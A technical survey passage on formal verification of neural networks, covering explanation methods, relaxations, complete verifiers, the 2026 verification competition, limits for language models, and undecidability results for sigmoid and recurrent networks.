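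The program must query the verifier at least once per pixel, so it runs slowly even on modest networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) shortens run times by merging neurons that behave alike. The merged network returns a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output, so any reason sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. If the merged network is too coarse to show whether a pixel is needed in the reason, the program splits some of the merged neurons again.

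| Source | Task | Network | Mean time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Digits | Two hidden layers of 10 units | 3 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Traffic signs | Two small convolutional layers, one hidden layer of 20 units | 14 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues, incomplete verifier | Digits | 50,960 ReLUs | 31 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues, incomplete verifier | Traffic signs | 106,416 ReLUs | 2.4 hours |
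| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | Digits | Seven hidden layers of 200 units | 2 minutes |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Two convolutional and two other hidden layers | 20 minutes |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | Traffic signs | Two convolutional layers, one hidden layer of 128 units | 2.8 hours |

The two papers used different computers, networks and values of ε, so their times are not directly comparable. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merging neurons cut the time by 36% to 56%. For traffic signs, each explanation took 6.5 hours with the unmerged network.

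Anchors, a popular method that looks for sufficient features by sampling, took only about a second per image in the same experiments. But its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. Users of such methods may be getting quick answers that are usually false, at least by the exact definition.

On larger networks, even the best verifiers run out of time on some questions. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that this makes a complete verifier incomplete in practice. For a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the usual procedure returned an explanation that covered much of the image, because it kept every pixel on which the verifier had timed out. They sort pixels into those the verifier proved irrelevant, those for which it found a change in the classifier's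 verdict, and those it could not settle. In the image they show, the pixels with a known change formed a small group that suggested how to turn the digit into another one. The sorting still depends on the time limit, but a user can see which pixels were kept only because the verifier timed out.

Other work reduces the number of questions. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that tests features in batches and finds smaller explanations in less time. *FAME* frees many features at once without testing them in a fixed order, but two features can each be irrelevant alone and still matter together. At (0.5, 0.7), g is 1.2. If only one input falls by 0.15, g is 1.05, so the verdict is still "yes", but if both do, g drops to 0.9. *FAME* therefore uses a verifier's bounds to calculate how much each feature could reduce the margin in the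 worst case, and frees a batch only if the total reduction is within the margin. Here the margin is 0.2 and each feature could reduce it by 0.15, so *FAME* could free one but not both. *FAME* produced sufficient reasons for a ResNet, a standard type of deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, though they may be larger than necessary because the bounds are loose.

A developer can also choose a model that makes questions easier to answer. In a neural additive model, a small separate network processes each feature, and the output is the sum of the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of questions needed for such models from linear or exponential in the number of features to logarithmic, and each question concerns only one of the small networks. According to the paper, verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, which limits all of these methods.

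### Low cost and human understanding

A full lookup table is very interpretable by the standard of Barceló and colleagues, because they measure computing time relative to the size of the model. A table for n yes-or-no features has 2^n rows, so a program can try all 2^n sets of features and check each against every row in time polynomial in the size of the table. If P and NP differ, lookup tables are therefore strictly more c-interpretable than decision trees for finding the smallest sufficient reason. But few people would learn more from a table with 10^30 rows than from a tree with ten leaves.

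The computation needed to answer a question also doesn't depend on what the features mean. If someone replaced every feature name in a bank's decision tree with a random string, a computer could answer the same questions just as quickly, but a loan officer could no longer use the answers. The earlier tree over single pixels has the same problem. The definition also compares whole classes of models by how the work grows in the worst case, so it doesn't measure how interpretable a particular network is. For example, every question about g is easy, although g belongs to the class that does worst in the table.

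Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability and note that its conclusions depend on which questions one picks. Their results are better read as a measure of how much a computer can help someone who already has a question, which is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a protected feature ever changes a decision.

Even a correct answer may not help a person much. An average explanation of 181 pixels covers almost a quarter of a digit image, and its size depends on ε. For one image of a zero from Wu and colleagues, the network's classification stays the same under every change of up to 1%, so the explanation at that setting is empty. At larger settings it grows to include part of the black background, where a white stroke would have made a different digit. A person who looked only at the white strokes would have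 missed this information about the network. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite experiments in which reasons of this kind helped people predict a model better than additive scores did. Those experiments test whether people can use the answers, which computational complexity does not measure.

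## How complete verification works and what it costs

A method such as VeriX sends a verifier at least one question per pixel, so the time each answer takes limits which networks the method can explain. A verifier can settle some questions about large networks within minutes, but verifiers have run for days on questions about a network of 300 units. The claim that g never exceeds 2.75 on the square is a small enough example to show why the time varies so much.

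### Proving the claim about g

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 because it treats the two hidden units as unrelated. A better method has to track how both units depend on the inputs and handle the bend in each ReLU. One way is to use a *relaxation*, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly some things it can't. If the claim holds for the relaxation, it also holds for the network.

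The usual relaxation of a ReLU is a triangle. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. On a graph, the output a is flat from l to 0 and then rises in a straight line to u. The triangle relaxation allows every point between that bent line and the straight line joining its ends:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

Both units of g have l = -2 and u = 2, so the last constraint becomes a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two units gives

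g ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, a connection between the units that interval arithmetic missed. But the bound of 3 is more than 2.75, so the answer is still "unknown". This relaxation can't give a bound below 3, because at (1, 0) each unit's input is 1 and the triangle allows each an output of 1.5, for a total of 3.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers other ways to enclose a network's behaviour, including zonotopes. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between -1 and 1. The usual zonotope for a ReLU also gives 3 for g. Each ReLU adds a new unknown, and a program can limit the number of unknowns, which saves time but reduces precision.

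Branch and bound goes further by splitting the question into cases and bounding each one. Here it splits first on whether the sum unit is on or off, and then, only where necessary, on the difference unit:

| Case | Upper bound on g | Largest value on the square | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum unit off | (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | Settled |
| Sum unit on | (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 | 3 | Split again |
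| Sum unit on, difference unit on | 2·x1 | 2 | Settled |
| Sum unit on, difference unit off | x1 + x2 | 2 | Settled |

Every point of the square falls into one of the three settled cases, which are the leaves of the search tree, so g never exceeds 2 and the claim holds.

The same procedure is complete for any ReLU network with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and a linear program can find its exact maximum. A network with n units has at most 2^n combinations of on and off units, so the search must end. For 300 units that limit is about 10^90, so a practical verifier has to settle most cases long before fixing every unit.

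Many units are stable, meaning they are always on or always off over the region, so they never need a split. The network k, which returns the same outputs as g on the square, has a third unit whose input is x1 - x2 + 2. This input is never negative on the square, so the unit is stable and k needs no more splits than g.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also cut up the input region. If we cut the square along x2 = 0, then in the upper half x1 + x2 lies between -1 and 2, and x1 - x2 lies between -2 and 1. These tighter ranges give tighter triangles:

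g ≤ 2(x1 + x2 + 1)/3 + (x1 - x2 + 2)/3 = x1 + x2/3 + 4/3 ≤ 8/3.

The lower half gives the same bound by symmetry. Since 8/3 is about 2.67, this proves the claim with two pieces instead of three.

Cutting the inputs is less reliable for claims with no slack, such as the true claim that g never exceeds 2. At the corner (1, 1), the difference unit's input is zero, so any box around that corner, however small, contains points where the unit is on and points where it is off. The triangle then allows the unit a small positive output at the corner, which puts the bound slightly above 2, so the program would keep cutting forever. Splitting on the units proves the claim with the same three leaves as before.

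Input splitting also takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows, since halving each of 784 pixel ranges once would produce 2^784 pieces. PyRAT, a French verifier, therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and units on larger ReLU networks. It is complete for ReLU networks, meaning it will always return true or false "given enough time", according to its developers' entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

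### Three families of complete verifier

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to postpone splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by treating each unit's input and output as separate variables. At first it ignores the rule that connects them. To look for a violation of the 2.75 claim, it might start at (1, 0) with both units' outputs set to 1.4, for a total of 2.8, even though each unit's input is 1 and its output should be too. It then corrects one unit at a time, and splits a unit into on and off cases only after repeated corrections. Marabou, a 2019 successor, handles more kinds of network and can divide the work among processors.

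A second approach hands the whole question to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake developed an efficient version, published in 2019. Each unstable unit gets a variable d that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, with these constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z - l(1 - d).

If d = 1, the constraints force a = z, and if d = 0, they force a = 0. If d can take any value from 0 to 1, they give the triangle relaxation again. For g, the solver would first find the relaxed maximum of 3, for instance at (1, 0) with d = 0.75 for both units. Each unit must be either on or off, so the solver would then set one of the variables to 0 or 1 and solve again. This is also branch and bound, and in 2018 Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex fits the same description.

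Solving a linear program for every case is slow and makes poor use of graphics processors (GPUs). The third family replaces the linear programs with *bound propagation*. For example, CROWN puts one straight line above each ReLU and one below it, then substitutes backwards from the output until only the inputs remain, as in the calculation that gave x1 + 2. In a deep network, the program also has to find l and u for the units in each layer, but it can do nearly everything with matrix multiplications, and a GPU can process many cases at once.

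The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Its team describes it in the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The α stands for adjustable slopes. Any line a = αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so the program can tune α by gradient ascent to get the tightest bound. The β brings in what a split has established. In the case where the sum unit is on, x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so for any β ≥ 0

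g ≤ g + β(x1 + x2),

and any upper bound on the right side is also an upper bound on g. The program tunes β too. The three leaves for g don't need this, since β = 0 already gives 2, but it matters when a case covers only a small part of the input region. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out some of the impossible behaviour a relaxation allows, and it uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

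NeuralSAT combines these bounds with a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off choices leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations keep the network's weights and the coefficients of its relaxation on a single GPU. They adapt two methods for training large models across several GPUs. This lets verifiers handle larger networks, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases they must check.

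### Why verification is NP-complete

When Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, they also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Their proof converts any 3-SAT formula into a network, so a fast complete verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A version with one hidden layer works as follows:

1. Give the network one input per logical variable, between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
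2. Add one hidden unit for each clause. The clause "p or q or not r" fails only when p and q are false and r is true, so its unit computes ReLU(r - p - q). This is 1 in that one case and 0 for every other setting of true and false.
3. Add two hidden units for each input x, combined as ReLU(x) - ReLU(2x - 1). This penalty is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between, so it penalises inputs that are neither true nor false.
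4. Let the output be 1 minus all the clause units and all the penalties.

The terms subtracted in the last step are never negative on the box, so the output reaches 1 only if every clause holds and every input is 0 or 1. The output therefore stays below 1 on the whole box exactly when the formula has no solution. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition uses an encoding of the same size but puts the penalties in a second output.

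The proof also has to show that the problem is in NP, meaning that someone can confirm a "violated" answer quickly. If they are told which units are on and which are off, they can use linear programming to search for a counterexample in polynomial time.

In 2021 Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the original proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and simple specifications, and even for networks whose weights take only a few different values. The network in the construction has the same layout as g, with more inputs and units.

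So unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast even on all networks with one hidden layer.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Individual verification questions can be easy even though the general problem is NP-complete, and the theorem doesn't show that the networks people train are hard to verify.

The number of inputs can greatly affect how many cases need checking. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches between on and off along a straight line, and n lines cut a square into at most 1 + n + n(n - 1)/2 pieces. That is 4 pieces for g and 5,051 for a network with 100 hidden units. A computer can check 5,051 pieces one by one, even though 100 units have 2^100 conceivable patterns of on and off.

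Verifiers can solve some logic formulas that have been deliberately encoded as neural networks. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 such formulas, with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, and four of the competition's 13 verifiers solved all of them. These formulas were random and modest in size, so they were easier than formulas chosen to defeat the solver.

Better methods have made verification much faster on an old benchmark, ACAS Xu, even though the problem is NP-complete. The benchmark is a set of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of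 them.

The way a network computes its function also affects the difficulty. Interval arithmetic bounds g by 4 but k by 6, although their outputs on the square are identical. A tool called ReluSplitter creates test problems by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition is the best public evidence of what verifiers can do. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Anyone could propose a benchmark, which is a set of related questions, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The regular track used the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, which together contained 3,373 questions about 467 networks.

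A correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scored 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

| Verifier | Place | Score | Proved "holds" | Found a violation | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
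| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that Kaulen wrote as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, yet it settled 46% of the questions. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the more computationally demanding methods mostly help to prove that properties hold.

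Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines most of the methods described above, including a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new". It also came second in the smaller extended track, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. NeuralSAT lost all its points on two benchmarks to penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

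The winner settled 94% of the questions, but that figure is not an estimate of how often verification succeeds in general. Almost a third of the questions came from one benchmark, safeNLP, which covers sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without it, the winner's share falls to 91%. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and all teams chose their own settings. However, the α,β-CROWN team made at least two of its benchmarks harder by removing questions that the basic CROWN method could answer. Several organisers, including Bak, also entered verifiers.

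The results for individual benchmarks show how little the size of a network reveals about the difficulty of verifying it:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
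| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| ViT, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the competition. In its 18 questions, the number of pixel values that can change ranges from one to all 150,528. The time limits were also generous, averaging 20 minutes. When only a few pixels can change, and only slightly, most units are likely to be stable, and the size of the network matters much less. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, but they round many of their internal values to 1 or -1. No verifier proved any property of these networks, and all 36 of the winner's answers were counterexamples.

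The vision transformers have the same basic design as language models but are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The models classify only about 60% of images correctly. Each question is whether changing pixel values by at most 1/255 each can alter the classification.

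One verifier, ACT, returned "holds" for all 200 of these questions, while the winner settled 123. ACT's result is hard to interpret because the team had already removed nearly all the images for which it could find a counterexample, and a program that always printed "holds" would have done equally well. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound answers, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

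### Questions that run out of time

A competition benchmark contains selected questions, so it doesn't show how often a complete verifier fails on ordinary data. Kaulen measured this while preparing a benchmark from six image classifiers. He had produced them by certified training, which adjusts a network for tight bounds as well as accurate answers, so they should be easier to verify than most. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

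The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, or 5%. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts used about 35 days of computing time. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks.

These timeouts can affect practical decisions. Two of the networks classify small photographs, and the verifier checked whether changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 could alter a correct answer. For the narrower network, it proved 66.0% of test images safe and timed out on 6.6%. For the wider one, it proved 60.3% safe and timed out on 14.3%. The true share of safe images is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The narrower network has the better guarantee, but because the ranges overlap, either network could be the more robust one.

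For networks trained to withstand larger changes, of up to 8/255, verification timed out on only 1.3% of images. But these networks classified only about 57% of images correctly, compared with about 84% for the two networks above. A developer can train a network to be easier to verify, but may have to give up accuracy.

Kaulen then chose 60 questions from the full range of difficulty, including some that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them and Vibecheck 33.

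### The distance to language models

VGG-16 has slightly more parameters than the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million. Current models are far larger. Kimi K2, a 2025 model with downloadable weights, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and over 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Even an eight-billion-parameter model would need 32 GB to store its weights as 32-bit numbers, more than the 24 GB on the GPUs that most verifiers used in the competition.

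The results for the tiny vision transformers suggest that size is only part of the problem. Transformers contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so splitting units into on and off cases no longer guarantees an answer.

People also want to verify much broader properties of language models than of image models. A property of an image model usually covers small changes to one photograph, but a safety property of a language model might cover every possible prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. A verifier that uses the model's weights may cover many prompts at once, but it needs a compact description of those prompts.

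Researchers have therefore begun with narrower properties. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let every number in the list that represents each token in GPT-2 change slightly. They ask whether the model's next token stays the same, and whether a given attention head still gives the most weight to the same earlier token. In their calibration, the changes are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificate doesn't cover replacing even one word with another.

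Their results for a single early layer are full proofs. For the whole model, they estimate one of the error terms from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of up to 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case, so the whole-model results are weaker than verification in the usual sense. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, their method certified 41% of cases, while attacks found no violation in 91%. The method took about 45 minutes per sample.

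In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) work with GPT-2 and models of up to about two billion parameters, but check one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They estimate the range of values entering each layer from examples, so the separate results do not combine into a proof about the whole model. The NeuralSAT team has proposed ZonoGPT, a new way of representing sets of values that is meant for large GPT models.

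Most verifiers for models that process sequences handle one fixed length at a time and take longer as that length grows. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows how to avoid this for small models related to Mamba, a design that processes text with a fixed-size memory. It proves that a document's classification stays the same however many times a stretch of slightly altered text repeats before it, and the computation required for the proof doesn't depend on the number of repetitions. The method uses interval bounds, so it is sound but incomplete.

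## Limits of relaxations and networks with no known complete method

A verifier can often tighten loose bounds by splitting a question into more cases, as it did for g. But some methods stay incomplete however long they run. For some kinds of network, nobody knows a complete method, and for others, researchers have proved that none can exist.

### Relaxations that stay inexact

The maximum of g on the square is 2, but the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3. This relaxation describes each ReLU separately. In 2019, Salman and colleagues found that no such "single-neuron" relaxation gives exact bounds for every ReLU network, a limit researchers call the single-neuron convex barrier. It affects even functions as simple as the larger of two numbers. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that the triangle relaxation is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this function.

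One remedy is to describe several units together. Let a1 and a2 be the outputs of g's sum unit and difference unit. The two triangles only give a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2, but a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1 also holds everywhere on the square, and adding it lowers the bound to exactly 2. A relaxation with constraints that involve several units at once is called multi-neuron. The strongest one for a single layer uses the *convex hull* of all the input-output pairs the layer can produce, which is the smallest set that contains those pairs and the line segment between any two points of the set.

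For a network with one hidden layer, the convex hull always gives exact bounds, because a linear output reaches its largest value over the hull at one of the points that define it. Finding the hull can take a very long time, since verifying even these networks is NP-hard. For deeper networks, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the strongest relaxation of each layer does not always give exact bounds, even with unlimited time.

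Their example has two inputs between -1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

u1 = ReLU(-x1 - 1.5·x2 - 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(-x1 + 1.5·x2 - 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes |u1 - 1| + |u2 - 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. The relaxation fails as follows:

1. The true minimum is 1. If either unit is off, its term is |0 - 1| = 1. If both are on, u1 + u2 = -2·x1 - 1, which is at most 1, so the two terms add up to at least 1.
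2. The input (-1, -1) gives (u1, u2) = (2, 0), and the input (-1, 1) gives (0, 2). The convex hull therefore contains the midpoint (1, 1), although no input produces it.
3. At (1, 1), the output would be 0. Constraints on the next layer can't rule this point out, because they only describe what that layer does with the values it receives. The lower bound is therefore at most 0.

The output never falls below 0.5, but no relaxation that treats the layers one at a time can prove this. Multiplying the output by 100 makes the error at least 100. The general theorem is that for any input region with flat sides and any number T, there is a ReLU network on which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation has an error of at least T in the minimum. The same holds for the maximum.

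A relaxation can also have constraints that span several layers. If they span the whole network, the bounds are exact, because the relaxation then contains the convex hull of all input-output pairs. Mao and colleagues prove that no smaller fixed fraction of the layers is enough, not even 99%. In their proof, they take a network like the one above and insert layers between its two halves that only copy u1 and u2. With enough copying layers, no single constraint reaches from the first half to the second, so the relaxation still includes the point (1, 1). If the constraints span 90% of the layers, about ten times as many copying layers as original layers are enough.

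They call this result the *universal convex barrier*, and they checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The barrier also applies to networks with some other common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. For any given relaxation, the theorem supplies a network that defeats it, but the choice of network depends on the relaxation. The theorem doesn't show that the same network defeats every relaxation, or that the networks people train resemble it.

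### Restoring exact bounds

Splitting solves the problem in the example by checking three cases separately: the first unit is off, the second is off while the first is on, or both are on. In each case the possible pairs (u1, u2) form a line segment or a triangle, so taking the convex hull adds no impossible points and the bound is exactly 1. In general, Mao and colleagues prove that their strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any piece of the input region whose image at every layer is convex with flat sides. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a verifier can always split the input region into pieces that meet this condition.

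They also prove that branch and bound never needs more cases with this relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and give an example where it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly, a common single-neuron method. However, the comparison assumes that the single-neuron search keeps splitting until every unit is fixed as on or off. Real verifiers stop as soon as a bound settles the claim, as happened for g when only the sum unit had been fixed. The practical saving is therefore probably smaller, and each multi-neuron bound takes longer to compute.

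The other way to restore exact bounds is to rewrite the network without changing its outputs. In the example, we can replace the output y with 1 + ReLU(y - 1). This leaves the output unchanged because y is never below 1, but any relaxation now gives a lower bound of 1. Mao and colleagues prove that such a rewriting always exists, but a verifier can't use it because we have to know the minimum to construct it.

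Their result about the larger of two numbers is more useful. For inputs between 0 and 1, a network can compute it as

x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2).

The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. If the constraint on the ReLU can also involve x2, it can include the fact that the ReLU's output is at most 1 - x2, which lowers the bound to exactly 1. Some ways of writing a function are therefore much easier to verify than others. Mao and colleagues suggest training networks with multi-neuron relaxations in mind.

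### Sigmoid and tanh networks

Splitting works for ReLU networks because it eventually leaves only linear pieces. Many networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) or tanh(z) = (e^z - e^(-z))/(e^z + e^(-z)), which have no linear pieces.

For example, we can replace both ReLUs in g with tanh:

h(x1, x2) = tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 - x2)

The maximum of h on the square is 2·tanh(1), about 1.523, at (1, 0). To check a claim that h never exceeds some threshold c, a program could cut the square into smaller and smaller boxes, then bound h and test a point in each box. If the maximum is below c, the bounds will eventually prove the claim. If it is above c, one of the test points will eventually be a counterexample. If it is exactly c, the claim is true, but the program may run forever.

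Splitting on the units avoids this problem for g, because linear programming can calculate the maximum of each linear piece exactly. But the maximum of a deep sigmoid network may be an expression with many nested exponentials. Calculating enough digits can show that two such expressions differ, but no number of matching digits proves that they are equal.

This difficulty leads to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski asked in the mid-twentieth century. He had found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers is true, provided the statement uses only addition, multiplication, order and the logical words "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". He asked whether such an algorithm exists if statements can also use the exponential function.

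*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects Tarski's question with verification in both directions. In one direction, an algorithm of the kind Tarski wanted would be a complete verifier for sigmoid and tanh networks, because every step of such a network can be written with exponentials. For example, y = σ(x) is the same as (e^x + 1)·y = e^x.

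The other direction turns Tarski's problem into questions about networks. A verification question can ask for a number a with σ(a) = x, so it can use inverse functions. For x between 0 and 1, the logarithms in these functions cancel to leave a single one:

σ⁻¹(x) - 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln(x)

With logarithms, we can multiply positive numbers by adding their logarithms and get exponentials by inverting the logarithm. A complete verifier for these networks would therefore settle Tarski's question.

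The term ln(1 + x) comes from NLReLU, a less common activation function that computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Isac and colleagues acknowledge that their proof currently depends on this term, so the equivalence holds for networks that mix sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU. For networks without NLReLU, a complete verifier might exist even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. Earlier work showed that verifying sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer is decidable, meaning some algorithm always gives the right answer in finite time.

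### Whether Tarski's problem is still open

Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true for the real numbers. The conjecture concerns n real numbers for which no sum of whole-number multiples is zero unless every multiplier is zero. It says that among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n have no polynomial relation with rational coefficients. In effect, this would rule out unexpected coincidences between numbers and their exponentials. A program needs that guarantee to decide whether two expressions are exactly equal.

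The problem still appears to be open. In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new proof that the algorithm exists and a short list of axioms that would settle every statement, but both depend on Schanuel's conjecture. They also point out that Macintyre and Wilkie had shown the problem to be equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so finding the algorithm would also mean proving something about these coincidences. In August 2026, *Raising to powers on the unit circle* still listed Schanuel's statement as a conjecture, and in September *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* still listed the existence of Tarski's algorithm as one.

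The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of AI-written papers from October, includes several on what algorithms can decide, but Tarski's problem is not among its listed topics. Because the list is only a selection, this is weak evidence that the problem is still open.

### Allowing a small error

The difficulty disappears if the verifier only has to find a network's maximum to within some tolerance ε. For h, a simple grid search is enough. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so moving both inputs by up to 0.0025 changes h by at most 0.01. If we divide the square into 400 by 400 small squares and run h at the centre of each, the largest of the 160,000 outputs is within 0.01 of the true maximum. This proves, for instance, that h never exceeds 1.6. A tolerance of 0.01 is too large to settle a claim whose threshold is 1.5232, but a smaller one would settle it.

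The same method would need far too many points with 784 inputs. According to Isac and colleagues, finding the maximum to within a tolerance is NP-complete for networks whose activation functions have limited slope, including sigmoid and ReLU. So allowing a tolerance turns a problem with no known complete method into one about as hard as ordinary ReLU verification.

They also prove that this form of question is more general than it looks. Suppose a specification concerns two outputs and asks whether some input makes both y1 and y2 at least zero. We can add two ReLUs to the network and ask whether

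-ReLU(-y1) - ReLU(-y2)

ever reaches zero, since it does so only when neither output is negative. They treat any combination of linear conditions on the outputs in a similar way, adding only a few units for each part of the specification. The tolerance then applies to the new output. Isac and colleagues note that it would be more intuitive to allow a small error in every neuron, and leave the relation between the two kinds of tolerance for later work.

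An approximate answer is good enough for most engineering purposes. A developer who needs an output to stay below 1.6 would probably not want to rely on a network whose maximum is 1.5999999. If the tolerance is too large to separate the maximum from the threshold, the verifier can return "unknown" and remain sound.

### Networks that no verifier can settle

No complete verifier can exist for some classes of networks. Proofs of this build on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Turing used an idealised computer with unlimited memory, now called a Turing machine. If a class of networks can imitate every Turing machine, a verifier that could always tell whether such a network ever produces a certain output could also decide whether any program stops.

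Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and feed their hidden values back in at each step. Isac and colleagues cite proofs that recurrent networks with sigmoid-type units can simulate any Turing machine. A fixed number of units can replace unlimited memory because a single number with unlimited precision can store any amount of data. For example, a number s can encode a stack of 0s and 1s, with s = 0 for the empty stack. Putting a 0 on top changes s to s/4 + 0.25, and putting a 1 on top changes it to s/4 + 0.75. The top symbol is 1 exactly when s is at least 0.75. Multiplying s by 4 and then subtracting 1 if the top symbol is 0, or 3 if it is 1, removes that symbol. Two such stacks can serve as a Turing machine's memory.

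Each symbol uses two binary digits of s, so the method depends on unlimited precision. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for about a dozen symbols. A recurrent network that stores its values in fixed-width numbers has finitely many states, so a verifier can in principle explore all of them, even for sequences of unlimited length. But a network with 1,000 hidden values of 16 bits each can have up to 2^16,000 states.

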